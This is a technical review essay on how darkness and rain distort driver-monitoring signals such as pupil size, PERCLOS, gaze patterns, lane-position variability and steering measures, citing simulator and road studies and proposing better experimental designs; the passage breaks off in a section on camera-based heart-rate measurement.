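Pupils widen when people think hard, so a camera could in principle detect a distracted driver who is still looking at the road. But they usually widen by only a few tenths of a millimetre, while going from bright light to darkness widens them by more than two millimetres.

Pupil size varies too much between people for a fixed threshold to work. In *Mesopic conditions optimise the detection of visual function loss in drivers*, pupils averaged 4.7 millimetres in bright light (range 3.2 to 7.0) and 6.2 millimetres in dim light (range 4.9 to 7.6). A pupil of 5.5 millimetres could therefore belong to someone in either condition, whether relaxed or working hard.

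The obvious remedy is to correct for luminance by predicting the pupil's size from the amount of light, subtracting the prediction from the measured size and attributing the remainder to mental effort. This requires measuring the light very accurately. In the experiment by Salari and colleagues, the light at the eye fell from 21.61 to 0.11 lux, a factor of nearly 200, while the average pupil widened by 2.17 millimetres. If the pupil widens by about the same amount each time the light halves, that amount is nearly 0.3 millimetres. A light reading that is off by a factor of two would then create an error about as large as the effect of mental effort.

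A light sensor on the dashboard could easily be wrong by that much, because the light that reaches the eye depends on where the driver is looking. That light rises when a driver glances from an unlit road to a bright screen, even though the light on the sensor stays the same. Averaging over several minutes would smooth out passing streetlights, but it would also hide short periods of distraction.

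Drewes and colleagues point out that mental workload changes pupil size even under carefully controlled light. At night, darkness widens the pupils directly and may also make driving harder, which widens them further. If engineers calculated a normal night-time pupil size from recordings of drivers at night and subtracted it, they would also remove the widening caused by the extra effort that night driving normally requires, which is part of what they want to measure. I expect pupil size to be useful mainly for comparing the same driver over short periods of steady light, which are rare on a road with oncoming traffic.

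### Eyelids, headlights and PERCLOS

PERCLOS does not depend on the direction of gaze. Dasgupta and colleagues count an eye as closed when the eyelids are at least 80% closed over the pupil. They classify the driver as drowsy when PERCLOS exceeds 15% over three minutes, or 27 seconds of closure. Occasional mistakes in single images have little effect at that threshold. If an alert driver's true PERCLOS is 5% and the software misreads 2% of open-eye images as closed, the measured PERCLOS is 6.9%. The software would have to misread about 11% of open-eye images to classify the same driver as drowsy.

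Squinting makes such misreadings more likely. An eye that is 80% closed has a gap of about two millimetres between the lids. If a driver squints at headlights and narrows the gap to five millimetres, an accurate camera still classifies the eye as open. But an error of three millimetres is enough to make it register as closed, compared with eight for a fully open eye. Glare can also make the driver blink. Timing helps to distinguish these reactions from sleepiness, because a squint should end soon after the other car has passed, while a sleepy driver's eyelids can droop even without oncoming traffic.

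Wide pupils can cause the opposite error if software measures how much of the pupil the eyelid covers. At the average pupil sizes from Rateaux and colleagues, an upper lid that droops to one millimetre below the pupil's centre covers 82% of the pupil's height in bright light but 68% in darkness. The same droop therefore counts as closed by day and open at night. Measuring the gap between the eyelids avoids this problem.

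Blink duration is another sign of drowsiness, because sleepy people tend to blink more slowly. Measuring it requires a fast camera. At the 9.5 images a second that Dasgupta and colleagues processed, a 0.2-second blink appears in about two images and a 0.3-second blink in about three, so losing a single image to glare could hide the difference.

PERCLOS increases with sleepiness. The review *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness* lists increases after sleep deprivation, on nurses' drives home from night shifts and during night driving on motorways. It also lists an increase during the early-afternoon dip in alertness, which night-time darkness cannot explain. The motorway result is harder to interpret because drivers at night are sleepier but also face headlights.

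However, low PERCLOS is not good evidence of alertness in every driver. In *On-road driving impairment following sleep deprivation differs according to age*, sleep deprivation raised PERCLOS in younger adults but not detectably in older ones, although self-rated sleepiness rose with no significant difference between the age groups. In *Mind the road*, PERCLOS was higher in partial automation than in manual driving, even though the drivers were rested and their sleepiness ratings did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that the drivers were drowsier than they realised, which is plausible, but PERCLOS alone cannot confirm it.

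Researchers need two checks to distinguish errors in eyelid measurement from sleepiness. One is to label the eyelids in the night recordings by hand and see whether the camera measured them correctly. The other is a measure of sleepiness that does not come from the eyelids, such as brain activity or the driver's own rating.

### When software learns to recognise night

Many drowsiness detectors are classifiers that learn from recordings labelled "alert" or "sleepy". The easiest way to collect these is to record rested people by day and tired people at night. But a classifier trained on such recordings can get good results by detecting darkness rather than sleepiness.

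*Illustration only: invented numbers of drives.*

| Driver's state | Light | Dark |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 10 |
| Sleepy | 10 | 90 |

A classifier that labels every dark drive "sleepy" and every daylight drive "alert" is right about 180 of these 200 drives, or 90%, without using any information about the driver. Testing it on new people recorded in the same way would not expose the problem. If there were 50 drives for each combination of lighting and driver state, its accuracy would fall to 50%. It would give a false alarm for every alert driver at night and miss every sleepy driver by day.

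Even if the software isn't given the time, infrared images can reveal whether it is day or night through sunlight, bright windows and differences in pupil size. Reducing each image to eyelid measurements removes most of these clues, but leaves squinting and differences in how the software measures the eyes. For example, Dasgupta and colleagues use one method to find the eyes by day and another at night, so a difference in PERCLOS between day and night could come partly from the change of method.

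People are sleepier at night, so a designer could reasonably make a system more cautious after midnight. But the time of day doesn't show whether a particular driver is sleepy, and a night-shift worker who slept all day may be wide awake. The designer needs to know how much of the system's accuracy comes from the time of day and how much from the eye measurements.

A study can separate the effects of darkness from those of drowsiness by having each driver complete four drives: alert in light, alert in darkness, sleepy in light and sleepy in darkness. In a simulator, all four can take place at the same time of day, so that the body clock does not change along with the lighting. The dark drives should include headlight glare, and the order of the drives should vary between drivers. Bright light can make people more alert, so researchers need to measure sleepiness on every drive instead of inferring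 it from the previous night's sleep.

*Illustration only: invented average PERCLOS values.*

| Driver's state | Light | Dark |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 4% | 7% |
| Sleepy | 12% | 15% |

Here, sleepiness adds eight percentage points and darkness adds three. A study that compared only alert drivers in light with sleepy drivers in darkness would find an 11-point difference and attribute all of it to sleepiness. If the value for sleepy drivers in darkness were 20% instead, darkness would also change the effect of sleepiness, and subtracting three points from night readings would not correct them.

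Existing experiments cover parts of this design. *The Effect of Partial Sleep Deprivation and Time-on-Task* compared the same young drivers after a full night's sleep and a short one, measuring PERCLOS and weaving within the lane over 50 minutes of monotonous driving. The two 2025 pupil studies, by Salari and colleagues and by Rateaux and colleagues, changed the light but not how much people had slept. Neither kind of experiment can show how darkness and sleepiness combine. A simulator study that already compares rested and tired drivers could test this by running each drive twice, once in light and once in darkness.

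## Do drivers look at different things in rain and at night?

Drivers seem to hold their gaze on each point for longer in rain, but studies disagree about whether they check the speedometer more often or scan the road more widely. There is less evidence about night, and most of it comes from one simulator experiment, in which darkness changed experienced drivers' gaze very little. These are changes in how drivers behave, so even a perfectly accurate camera would record them.

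### One commuter in February rain and June sun

Farhani and colleagues recorded the one commuter in their study on a 24-kilometre route that the driver took every week, mostly on a county road with a limit of 80 km/h. The rainy drive took place on 15 February 2025 and the sunny one on 27 June, and each lasted about 30 minutes. The driver wore Neon glasses, which film the road and mark where the wearer is looking 30 times a second.

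The researchers divided each drive into ten-second pieces and used an algorithm called DBSCAN to find clusters of gaze points in each piece. They then ran the algorithm on the cluster centres from the whole drive to find a few main areas of gaze. They assigned each fixation (a pause of the gaze on one point, here for at least 0.2 seconds) to the nearest area and counted the moves between areas. Converting the counts to proportions gives a Markov transition matrix, a table of probabilities such as the chance that a driver who is looking at the road will look at the mirror next.

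On both drives, the driver looked mainly at the road and also checked the rear-view mirror. The other two areas were on the dashboard in the rain and in the upper left of the windscreen in the sun, where Farhani and colleagues suggest the driver was looking at things like clouds or birds. The average fixation lasted 0.25 seconds in the sun and 0.53 in the rain, and the average vertical direction of gaze rose from −10.26 degrees in the sun to −7.34 in the rain. The researchers conclude that rain increased the driver's mental load and made the driver look further down the road.

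The two drives differed in more than rain. The sun is much higher in June, the roadside looks different, and the driver had four more months of practice on the route. The paper gives no speeds or traffic levels for either drive.

The rise in average vertical gaze is also hard to interpret, because extra glances at the dashboard should have lowered it. Looking further ahead could explain the rise, but so could the position of the glasses. Their camera moves with the head, and the paper describes no correction for this. If the driver lowered their chin in the rain, or the glasses sat differently on the nose, the road would appear higher in the image. Wider pupils under a February sky could also account for part of the three-degree rise, since Salari and colleagues measured a false shift of almost one degree in the same model of glasses. Head movement also casts doubt on the explanation involving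 clouds and birds, because the road ahead moves to the left of the image when the head turns right.

The statistical tests make the results look more certain than they are. Farhani and colleagues compared the two drives with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of independent measurements could come from the same distribution, and found p-values below 0.0001. But gaze samples taken a thirtieth of a second apart are not independent. A fixation of 0.53 seconds produces about 16 nearly identical samples, and the test counts each as new evidence. Even a correct test could show only that these two drives differed, and two sunny drives might differ too. NEUTC's *A Naturalistic Study of Driver Attention and Response to Vulnerable Road Users*, from a transport research centre in Massachusetts, used a more suitable method for a different question. Its 24 participants each drove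 a fixed route twice, and the researchers analysed the results with a mixed-effects model, which can allow for repeated observations of the same person.

Farhani and colleagues did not measure mental load separately, but another experiment makes their interpretation plausible. In *Multimodal sensor-based response mechanisms of drivers under adverse weather conditions*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 30 people drive the same simulated urban road for six minutes in each of four kinds of weather, in varying order and with the same level of traffic. On a scale from 0 to 80, the drivers rated their workload at 27.4 in clear weather and 38.3 in heavy rain. On a nine-point scale, they rated their sleepiness at 2.0 in clear weather and 3.6 in the rain. The experiment did not track the drivers' eyes, so it cannot show whether longer fixations accompany the higher workload, the greater sleepiness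 or neither.

### Instructors and learners in a simulator

*Driver's visual attention as a function of driving experience and visibility* (Konstantopoulos, Chapman and Crundall, 2010) compared day, night and rain using 10 driving instructors and 11 learners. Each participant drove the same simulated urban route three times, for about five minutes each time, and the order of the conditions varied. Konstantopoulos's doctoral thesis, *Investigating drivers' visual search strategies* (2009), gives the detailed results.

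| Average per drive | Day | Night | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation length, instructors | 0.41 s | 0.42 s | 0.46 s |
| Fixation length, learners | 0.52 s | 0.54 s | 0.64 s |
| Fixations on speedometer, instructors | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Fixations on speedometer, learners | 15.3 | 17.5 | 8.3 |
| Fixations on rear-view mirror, instructors | 17.1 | 17.1 | 12.3 |
| Fixations on rear-view mirror, learners | 17.3 | 11.0 | 12.6 |

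The average fixation length for both groups rose by 18% in rain, from 0.47 seconds by day to 0.55, whereas the Canadian commuter's more than doubled. Drivers also made fewer fixations in rain (529, compared with 614 by day), but this largely follows from the longer fixations, since the number of fixations multiplied by their average length gives a total of about 290 seconds in both conditions.

The speedometer results contradict the Canadian ones. Instructors, the group most like experienced commuters, looked at the speedometer about as often in rain as by day, and learners looked at it about half as often. The simulator may have reduced the need to check, because a sign and a recorded message told drivers to slow down whenever they exceeded 30 miles an hour. Drivers in real rain also have other reasons to look at the dashboard. Farhani and colleagues mention the wiper and demisting controls,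 and a simulator's windscreen does not mist up.

Darkness had little effect on the instructors. Their average fixation was 11 milliseconds longer at night than by day, and they checked the mirror and the speedometer about as often in both. Learners checked the mirror less. The thesis compared day with the average of night and rain, and then night with rain, so it did not directly test day against night.

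The simulated night may also not have been dark enough. Konstantopoulos did not measure the screen's brightness, but the drivers' pupils were about a fifth wider at night than by day, which confirms that the scene was darker. In the rain, their pupils were on average the same size as by day, so dim light probably does not explain the longer fixations. Konstantopoulos suggests that rain reduced contrast and that new drops on the windscreen drew the drivers' attention, but acknowledges that realistic rain is very difficult to simulate.

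### Do drivers scan more widely in rain?

Konstantopoulos found no change across the three conditions in how widely drivers scanned from side to side. In each condition, instructors scanned more widely than learners, with standard deviations of about 10.6 degrees for instructors and 6.2 degrees for learners. The vertical spread was slightly smaller in rain (3.1 degrees) than at night (3.4 degrees).

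Tavakoli, Balali and Heydarian (2021) found in *How do Environmental Factors Affect Drivers’ Gaze and Head Movements?* that, on average, drivers' gaze on real roads varied most in rain and least in clear weather. They put cameras in six drivers' cars for about four weeks of everyday driving and estimated gaze from the videos with a free program called OpenFace. But two of the drivers had a narrower spread of gaze in rain, and the pattern also depended on whether a passenger was present.

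Side-to-side gaze did not differ significantly between cloudy and rainy weather, although both differed from clear weather. If rain itself had made the drivers scan more widely, it should have had an effect beyond that of clouds. One possible explanation is that OpenFace measured gaze less accurately under a dull sky, because random errors add to the measured spread:

measured spread² = true spread² + error²

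For example, if a driver's true spread is 10 degrees and the error rises from 4 to 8 degrees, the measured spread rises from 10.8 to 12.8 degrees even if the driver looks in the same places. Tavakoli and colleagues discarded video frames in which OpenFace had low confidence. This should remove some of these errors, but it may also have removed a larger share of the frames recorded in rain. They did not analyse night separately.

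Tavakoli and colleagues often describe a wider spread of gaze as distraction, but they had no separate measure of attention. Drivers who check the mirrors and side roads more often also have a wider spread. In the simulator, the instructors had a wider spread than the learners, so they would count as more distracted under this interpretation.

Wider scanning can also be a response to sudden events. *How the brain manages driving*, from the German institute IfADo, describes an experiment in which the institute's researchers recorded the brain activity, eye movements and steering of 32 simulator drivers in conditions such as sunshine, rain and fog. The researchers distinguish between a proactive mode, with steady gaze and steering, and a reactive mode that follows events such as abrupt braking or sharp turns. In the reactive mode, drivers' pupils widened, their steering became more erratic,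 and they looked around more often and over wider angles. IfADo's account doesn't include effect sizes or separate results for rain. If the distinction holds on real roads, a drive in rain could include both long, steady looks ahead and bursts of wide scanning, and average gaze measurements would depend on how many sudden events occurred. That might explain some of the disagreement between the studies, though none of them tested it.

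### How a fixed rule could misread a careful driver

The European Union has required gaze-based distraction warnings in every new car and light van since 7 July 2026, according to Clubic's *Sécurité routière* (2026), a French news report. These systems could count a careful driver's extra looks at the speedometer as distraction, but the simulator results suggest that those looks alone would rarely trigger a warning. Learners at night looked at the speedometer most, making 17.5 fixations in about five and a half minutes. If those fixations were of average length, they took up less than one second in every thirty, far below the ten seconds in Grover and Avery's example rule. The alert driver in the earlier worked example looked at the speedometer about seven times as much, for one second in every five. Farhani and colleagues do not report how long their commuter looked at the dashboard.

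False alarms become more likely when a task takes the driver longer. Finding the demister button in an unfamiliar car, for example, could easily take more than three seconds. A warning would then be correct that the driver was looking away from the road, even though the driver was trying to see it better.

Long fixations can come from careful looking through a wet windscreen, from being lost in thought or from fatigue, although studies of sleepy drivers have not consistently found longer fixations. A system that treated an average fixation of more than half a second as a warning sign would flag the average learner on a clear day, at 0.52 seconds, but not the average instructor in rain, at 0.46. It would also flag the Canadian commuter in rain but not in sun. This cut-off would therefore partly detect inexperience and bad weather.

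Tian and colleagues argue that if different kinds of weather affect drivers differently, a monitoring system needs a separate calibration for each. Tavakoli and colleagues go further and propose comparing each driver's gaze with that driver's own usual pattern in rain. This would account for the large differences between people, but the system would need enough data from rainy driving. One of their six drivers recorded more than 16 hours of video, of which only 13 minutes were in rain. A system in a new car might not collect enough data over a whole summer to establish its owner's usual gaze pattern in rain.

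A system that learns what is usual may also learn to accept unsafe behavior. If a driver often uses a phone in the rain, the system would treat looking down as normal in that weather.

### When a glance away is more dangerous

A more lenient rule for bad weather would prevent some of these false alarms, but looking away is more dangerous when the driver can't see far. Farhani and colleagues cite research that found crash rates up to 71% higher in rain. Slippery roads explain part of this, but Konstantopoulos cites a study in which the risk returned to normal once the rain stopped, even though the roads were still wet. This suggests that poor visibility is an important part of the danger. Konstantopoulos also cites evidence that people react more slowly in low light.

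Glancing away from the road can greatly increase how far a car travels before it stops. Suppose a driver on a wet, unlit road can see a pedestrian in dark clothes from 60 metres away, takes one second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The table shows the stopping distance from the moment the pedestrian comes into view, both when the driver is looking ahead and when the driver has just looked away.

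*Illustration only: calculated from the assumptions above.*

| Speed | Looking ahead | One-second glance away | Three-second glance away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 km/h | 72 m | 94 m | 138 m |
| 60 km/h | 44 m | 61 m | 94 m |

At 80 km/h, the driver cannot stop in time even without looking away. At 60 km/h, the driver can stop with 16 metres to spare, but a badly timed one-second glance uses up that margin. With a three-second glance, the limit in Grover and Avery's scheme, the driver needs much more distance to stop than they can see ahead. In the daytime rain that Tian and colleagues simulated, visibility was at least 200 metres, which is more than any of these stopping distances. The three-second limit is therefore much less safe on a dark, wet road than in daytime rain.

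The table also shows that a driver who glances at the speedometer for a second and keeps to 60 km/h stops in a shorter distance than one who drives at 80 km/h and never looks away from the road. A one-second look at a phone adds the same stopping distance as a look at the speedometer, but doesn't help the driver keep the speed down.

This suggests that on a dark, wet road, a system could warn sooner about a single long glance but tolerate more short looks at the speedometer. The extra tolerance would be safe only if the system could tell the speedometer from a phone held in front of it, which is difficult at night. Even if it can't, the earlier warning for long glances is useful, because a driver rarely needs three seconds to read a speed.

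## Are steering and lane-position signals reliable on dark, wet roads?

Lane-position signals are unreliable on dark, wet roads, because the camera that produces them can lose the lane markings or mistake something else for them. Steering sensors work in any weather, but wind, standing water and lower speeds change how an alert driver steers. Lane-centring assistance can make both signals useless, because the car then does the steering.

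### What the signals measure

SDLP, the standard deviation of lateral position, measures how much a car weaves within its lane. Software repeatedly records the car's distance from the lane markings and calculates how much that distance varies. A driver who always keeps 30 centimetres left of centre has an SDLP of zero. Tired drivers tend to weave more, so a rising SDLP can be a sign of drowsiness. Researchers who test sedating drugs on real roads often treat a rise of about 2.4 centimetres as a meaningful impairment, which is roughly the average effect of a blood alcohol level of 0.05%.

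The steering reversal rate is how often the driver changes steering direction by more than a minimum angle. In *Driver Condition Detection*, Langer, Abendroth and Bruder describe a trial of three-hour drives in monotonous surroundings at a test facility. As the drivers tired, they made fewer steering movements overall but more large ones. The reversal rate can therefore fall with fatigue if the minimum angle is small and rise if it is large. Drivers also differed a lot. Distraction can look similar, with a long stretch of no steering followed by a large, rapid correction.

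Time to lane crossing is how long the car would take to reach a lane marking if it kept drifting at the same rate:

time to lane crossing = distance to the marking / sideways speed

A wheel 0.6 metres from the lane marking and drifting towards it at 0.3 metres per second will reach it in two seconds. A short time to reach the marking can indicate that a distracted driver has let the car drift, but by then the car is already close to leaving its lane.

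| Measure | Sensor | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| SDLP | Outward camera that finds lane markings | Drowsiness |
| Steering reversal rate | Steering-angle sensor | Drowsiness, sometimes distraction |
| Time to lane crossing | Outward camera that finds lane markings | Distraction |

According to Langer and colleagues, Ford and Volvo tracked lane markings with a camera, while Volkswagen relied mainly on the steering angle. Neither approach is likely to catch the beginning of fatigue, because in road trials that Langer and colleagues describe, drivers' attention declined before their driving got worse.

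### Why lane markings fade on wet nights

White paint stands out by day because it reflects more light than asphalt does. On an unlit road at night, the camera depends on the car's headlights. Road paint contains tiny glass beads that reflect their light back towards the car. When a film of water covers the beads, much less of that light returns.

Wet asphalt also acts like a mirror. It reflects the car's own beams forwards, away from the camera. It also reflects oncoming headlights and streetlights towards the camera, which can create long, bright streaks that resemble lane markings.

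Spray reduces contrast by scattering light across the whole image. Contrast can be calculated as:

contrast = (brightness of marking − brightness of road) / brightness of road

Suppose a lane marking has a brightness of 3 and the road a brightness of 1, which gives a contrast of 2. If spray from a lorry adds 4 to both, the values become 7 and 5, and the contrast falls to 0.4. Worn markings have less paint and fewer beads, so they start with less contrast and disappear sooner.

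Volvo recognised this weakness in its 2007 system, which worked only where the camera could find good enough markings, as Deans and colleagues report.

Better training data can help a camera cope with bad weather. *SnowyLane* (2025) trained lane detectors on images of snow-covered rural roads and raised one measure of accuracy by about 80 percentage points over training on summer images, so the summer-trained detectors scored at most about 20% in snow. The paper also tried estimating the lane's position from roadside posts, which stay visible when snow covers the paint. These figures may not apply to rain, which the paper leaves for future work along with fog, because rain usually leaves markings faintly visible while snow can hide them completely. None of the studies described here measures how often a camera finds lane markings on a wet road at night.

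### AAA's tests in simulated rain

AAA has tested lane-keeping assistance, which relies on the same kind of camera, in simulated rain, but it did not test driver monitoring. AAA's *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021) reports tests of four 2020 crossovers, from Buick, Hyundai, Toyota and Volkswagen, in a nearly straight, clearly marked lane about 580 metres long. At 45 miles an hour (72 km/h), the test driver loosened their grip on the wheel and let the car steer. Each car made four dry runs in daylight, then four with the wipers running while a nozzle sprayed a litre of water a minute over the windscreen.

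In the simulated rain, the cars crossed a lane marking in 11 of 16 runs (69%). The Volkswagen left the lane in all four of its runs and the Toyota in two. The Hyundai drifted left at first, then recovered. The Buick swung from side to side even in the dry runs, and swung wider and more often in the spray.

The cars also crossed lane markings without the spray. *Driver-assistance technology can fail in rain, leading to crashes in AAA study*, an article from the car dealer RK Motors, puts the dry rate at 37%, which would be six of 16 runs. Even if all 32 runs were independent, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in six if the spray made no difference. The evidence is weaker still because repeated runs in the same car are not fully independent. The Volkswagen's four failures are more convincing than the overall percentages, because the only dry run in which AAA mentions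 a car leaving the lane altogether involved the Toyota.

The spray did not reach the road, so the tests isolated the effect of water on the windscreen. A real wet night adds darkness, faded markings, reflections and reduced grip. AAA also put a pattern of dirt and dead insects on the glass in front of the camera, which made little difference to lane-keeping.

AAA's *Rained Out* also reports that none of the cars gave a warning about the simulated rain. This is worrying for driver monitoring, where an unflagged error can be worse than a missing reading. But the tests can't show how often the cameras gave wrong lane positions, because a car can also leave its lane when the camera is right and the software steers badly.

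AAA's researchers measured each car's position by satellite and compared it with a surveyed map of the lane. Testers could use the same method in dry weather and in rain to calculate a car's true standard deviation of lateral position (SDLP) and compare it with the SDLP from the car's own camera.

AAA's braking tests used the same spray. Cars hit a stationary dummy car in 33% of runs at 35 miles an hour, compared with 17% without spray. Three of the four collisions in the spray involved the Toyota. These tests show little about how well cars detect lane markings, because the cars had to detect a large object directly ahead.

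Crash records do not show that lane assistance performs worse on wet roads. *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, analysed 78,607 crashes in which a single vehicle left the road. It compared the share of these vehicles that had lane assistance with the share among cars struck from behind, a type of crash on which lane assistance should have little effect.

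| Road surface | Equipped, road-departure crashes | Equipped, struck from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 10.0% | 15.0% | 0.67 |
| Wet | 8.8% | 14.1% | 0.62 |

The ratio is slightly lower on wet roads, whereas it should be higher if lane assistance often failed there. On unlit roads at night it is 0.67, compared with 0.63 in daylight. These figures are only weakly reassuring, because PARTS could not tell whether the assistance was switched on. Drivers may have turned it off in heavy rain, and the cars may differ in other ways, such as who drives them and where.

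### How measurement noise can look like drowsiness

Random errors can make a car appear to weave more than it does, just as they can make a driver's gaze appear to range more widely. Suppose an alert driver has a true SDLP of 0.20 metres, and the camera's readings have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.15 metres, unrelated to the car's movement. The observed value is then:

observed SDLP = √(0.20² + 0.15²) = 0.25 m

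A system with a hypothetical drowsiness threshold of 0.24 metres would warn this driver even though neither the driver nor the driving has changed. The extra five centimetres is about twice the increase that drug researchers treat as meaningful.

Even occasional camera errors can distort the standard deviation of lateral position (SDLP). If the software finds the lane marking correctly 90% of the time but follows a shiny strip of tar half a metre away for the other 10%, its errors have a standard deviation of 0.15 metres. Averaging successive readings would not help if the software followed the tar for several seconds. A constant error would not affect SDLP, which measures only variation.

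Time to lane crossing is even more sensitive to noise, because the software calculates sideways speed from changes in position. If it compares two readings a tenth of a second apart, each with a random error of 0.15 metres, the error in sideways speed is about 2 metres per second, seven times the actual drift in the earlier example. Averaging over a full second would make the estimate steadier, but it would take half of the two seconds before that car reaches the marking.

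Engineers could subtract the expected noise from SDLP, but subtracting too much would hide real drowsiness. Suppose a drowsy driver has a true SDLP of 0.25 metres and the camera's error that night is only 0.05 metres, giving an observed value of 0.255. If the software corrects for an error of 0.15 metres, the result is 0.21, which is below the invented threshold. The correction is therefore safe only if the software has an accurate estimate of the camera's error at that moment.

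Missing readings can also hide drowsiness. If the software keeps the last known position whenever the markings disappear, the car seems to hold a constant position in its lane, which lowers the measured standard deviation of lane position (SDLP).

### How rain changes the driving itself

Rain also changes how people drive, and an accurate sensor would record those changes. In *Driver Performance and Behavior in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Ahmed, Ghasemzadeh and colleagues (2018) used recordings of everyday driving from SHRP2, a large US research programme, to compare motorway trips in rain with trips by the same drivers on the same roads in clear weather. The odds that drivers slowed down were 1.55 times as high in rain as in clear weather. In moderate rain, drivers also left an average of 0.24 seconds more behind the car in front.

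Ahmed and colleagues also found that drivers were more likely to keep their lane poorly in heavy rain, when the standard deviation of lane position (SDLP) averaged 30.1 centimetres. They defined poor lane-keeping as an SDLP above 50 centimetres, a limit chosen with lane-departure warnings in mind. The SHRP2 cars measured lane position with a forward-facing camera, so some of the extra weaving could be measurement error, and the result cannot show how much the driving itself changed. The lane-keeping model included weather, traffic and speed, but not darkness.

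A simulator avoids this problem because it records the car's exact position. *Driving Simulation Study* (Anelli, 2014) tested 119 drivers on a simulated rural road on a rainy night. Drivers could see ordinary markings 1.5 seconds ahead (about 33 metres at 80 km/h) and enhanced markings 2.5 seconds ahead (about 56 metres). In one version of the simulation, they left their lane or the road less often with the enhanced markings. The enhanced markings did not help in an earlier version, perhaps because a display fault made roadside objects look lit from behind and distracted the drivers.

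Anelli's experiment had no dry drives for comparison, so it cannot show how much worse people drive on wet nights. It suggests, however, that faint markings can make people drive less accurately. Faint markings could therefore increase both the true standard deviation of lane position (SDLP) and the camera's error, which would make the two hard to separate on a real road.

Other features of the road affect SDLP. Brown, Milavetz and colleagues (2026), in *How standard deviation of lane position is affected by driving environment*, combined data from 1,719 people in 38 simulator studies. SDLP was higher in traffic and on roads with higher speed limits or only one lane in the driver's direction. It also differed by about two centimetres between two simulators, nearly as much as the rise that drug researchers treat as meaningful. A threshold set in one simulator could therefore give wrong results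 in another, and even more easily on a real road. The analysis did not cover rain or darkness.

Steering sensors don't need lane markings, but their signal is still hard to interpret in bad weather. Gusts of wind and water in the ruts push the car sideways, and an alert driver has to correct for them. Sideways acceleration is roughly proportional to the steering angle multiplied by the square of the speed, so a driver who slows from 100 km/h to 80 km/h has to turn the wheel about 1.6 times as far to produce the same sideways acceleration. More of these movements would then exceed a fixed minimum angle, which could make them look like the large corrections of a tired driver.

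Reduced grip can have the opposite effect, because a careful driver may avoid sudden steering on a slippery road. No single correction for rain would therefore suit every driver or every wet road. A system could account for wind and speed, as the Mercedes-Benz system does, but it would still have to distinguish movements made in response to the road from those caused by fatigue.

A system that sets its baseline from the driver's steering at the start of each trip can also miss drowsiness if the trip starts in rain and wind. It may treat frequent, large corrections as normal for that driver. If the driver becomes drowsy after the weather clears, their steering might then look no worse than it did at the start.

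Slowing down can also switch the monitoring off. Deans and colleagues report that Volvo's early system started working at 65 km/h and stopped below 60. Langer and colleagues describe a Mercedes-Benz system that worked only between 60 and 200 km/h. A driver who slowed to 55 km/h in heavy rain would have lost the drowsiness warning in either car.

### When the car does the steering

Lane-centring assistance steers continuously to keep the car near the middle of its lane, so the steering-angle sensor mostly records the software's movements and SDLP mostly measures how well the software steers. A driver could fall asleep while both signals stayed normal. For this reason, a review for the US regulator, cited by Deans and colleagues, considered steering input unsuitable for detecting drowsiness at Level 2.

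The signals can also be misleading. In AAA's tests, the Buick swung from side to side while the driver barely touched the wheel, and it swung more widely in the spray. A monitor that used lane position could easily have mistaken the car's poor steering for a drowsy driver's.

Simpler lane-keeping assistance steers only when the car approaches a lane marking, and so cuts short the largest drifts. These drifts have the most effect on the standard deviation of lateral position (SDLP), because the calculation squares each distance from the average position. A drowsy driver can therefore have a fairly normal SDLP as long as the assistance keeps correcting the car's path.

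One remedy is to count how often lane-keeping assistance corrects the steering. On a dry road, frequent corrections could be a good sign of drowsiness. On a wet night, the count could also rise because the camera misplaced the lane markings, or fall because it could not find them.

Lane assistance and lane-based monitoring often share a forward-facing camera, so both can stop working when the camera can't detect the lane markings. The driver then has to steer, and the steering-angle sensor records the driver's own movements again. But the system may have no recent record of how that driver steers. While it collects one over the first few minutes, it cannot reliably distinguish a drowsy driver from an alert one who is struggling to see the lane.

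## Can additional sensors make up for the weak ones?

When a camera fails, other sensors can show that a driver is holding the wheel or breathing, and perhaps that the driver is getting drowsy. None of the alternatives described here can show where the driver is looking. They help most when darkness and rain don't also weaken them. Radar is the most promising because it needs no light, but its accuracy in rain is unknown.

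### What each sensor can and cannot show

*No study described here isolated the effect of rain, so the rain column mostly follows from how the sensors work.*

| Sensor | What it measures | Effect of darkness | Likely effect of rain | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torque sensor | Resistance of the hands to the wheel's movement | None | Gusts and ruts disturb the wheel | Gaze, or whether the driver is awake |
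| Touch sensor | Contact with the rim | None | Gloves or wet hands change the reading | Gaze, or whether the driver is awake |
| Electrical heart sensor | The heart's electrical signal, through the skin | None | Gloves and broken contact interrupt it | Gaze, or why the heart rate changed |
| Camera-based heart rate | Tiny changes in the skin's colour or brightness | Large for colour cameras, small for infrared | Dim light, more head movement | Why the heart rate changed |
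| Cabin radar | Movement of the chest | None | More body movement | Gaze, or whether the eyes are open |
| Thermal camera | Heat from the skin | None | Wet or cold skin changes the temperature | Gaze |

*Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use* (Carsten, Perrier and Jamson, 2023) explains that torque sensors respond slowly because a relaxed hand offers little resistance, so the software has to collect readings for a while before it can detect that nobody is holding the wheel. Touch sensors are faster. One manufacturer says its sensor can distinguish a full grip from a palm or a finger in under half a second.

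Neither kind of sensor shows that the driver's eyes are on the road, because a driver can hold the wheel with one hand and read a phone in the other. In a road study that Carsten and colleagues cite, drivers were more likely to handle their phones when using a Volvo system that required hands on the wheel than when driving manually. Some drivers also fool torque sensors by pressing a leg against the wheel or attaching an object to it.

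Electrodes on the steering wheel can record an electrocardiogram (ECG), the heart's electrical signal. *Heart Rate Estimation Using FMCW Radar* (Brandstetter, Knoch and Gauterin, 2025) lists gloves, sweat and interrupted hand contact as the main limits of this method. All three seem more likely on a cold, wet night, when the driver keeps reaching for the wipers and the demister. In a car that allows hands-free driving, the signal may disappear altogether.

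A thermal camera works in complete darkness, and software can track breathing from temperature changes around the nostrils. But it can't replace the near-infrared camera for tracking gaze, because ordinary glasses block the long-wave infrared it detects and the pupil barely stands out from the rest of the eye in thermal images. None of the road studies below tested a thermal camera.

### Can a camera measure heart rate in the dark?

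Each heartbeat changes the amount of blood in the skin and therefore how much light the skin absorbs. A camera can detect this as a slight flicker in the brightness of the face. The flicker is strongest in green light and much weaker in near-infrared, which is the light that works best at night.

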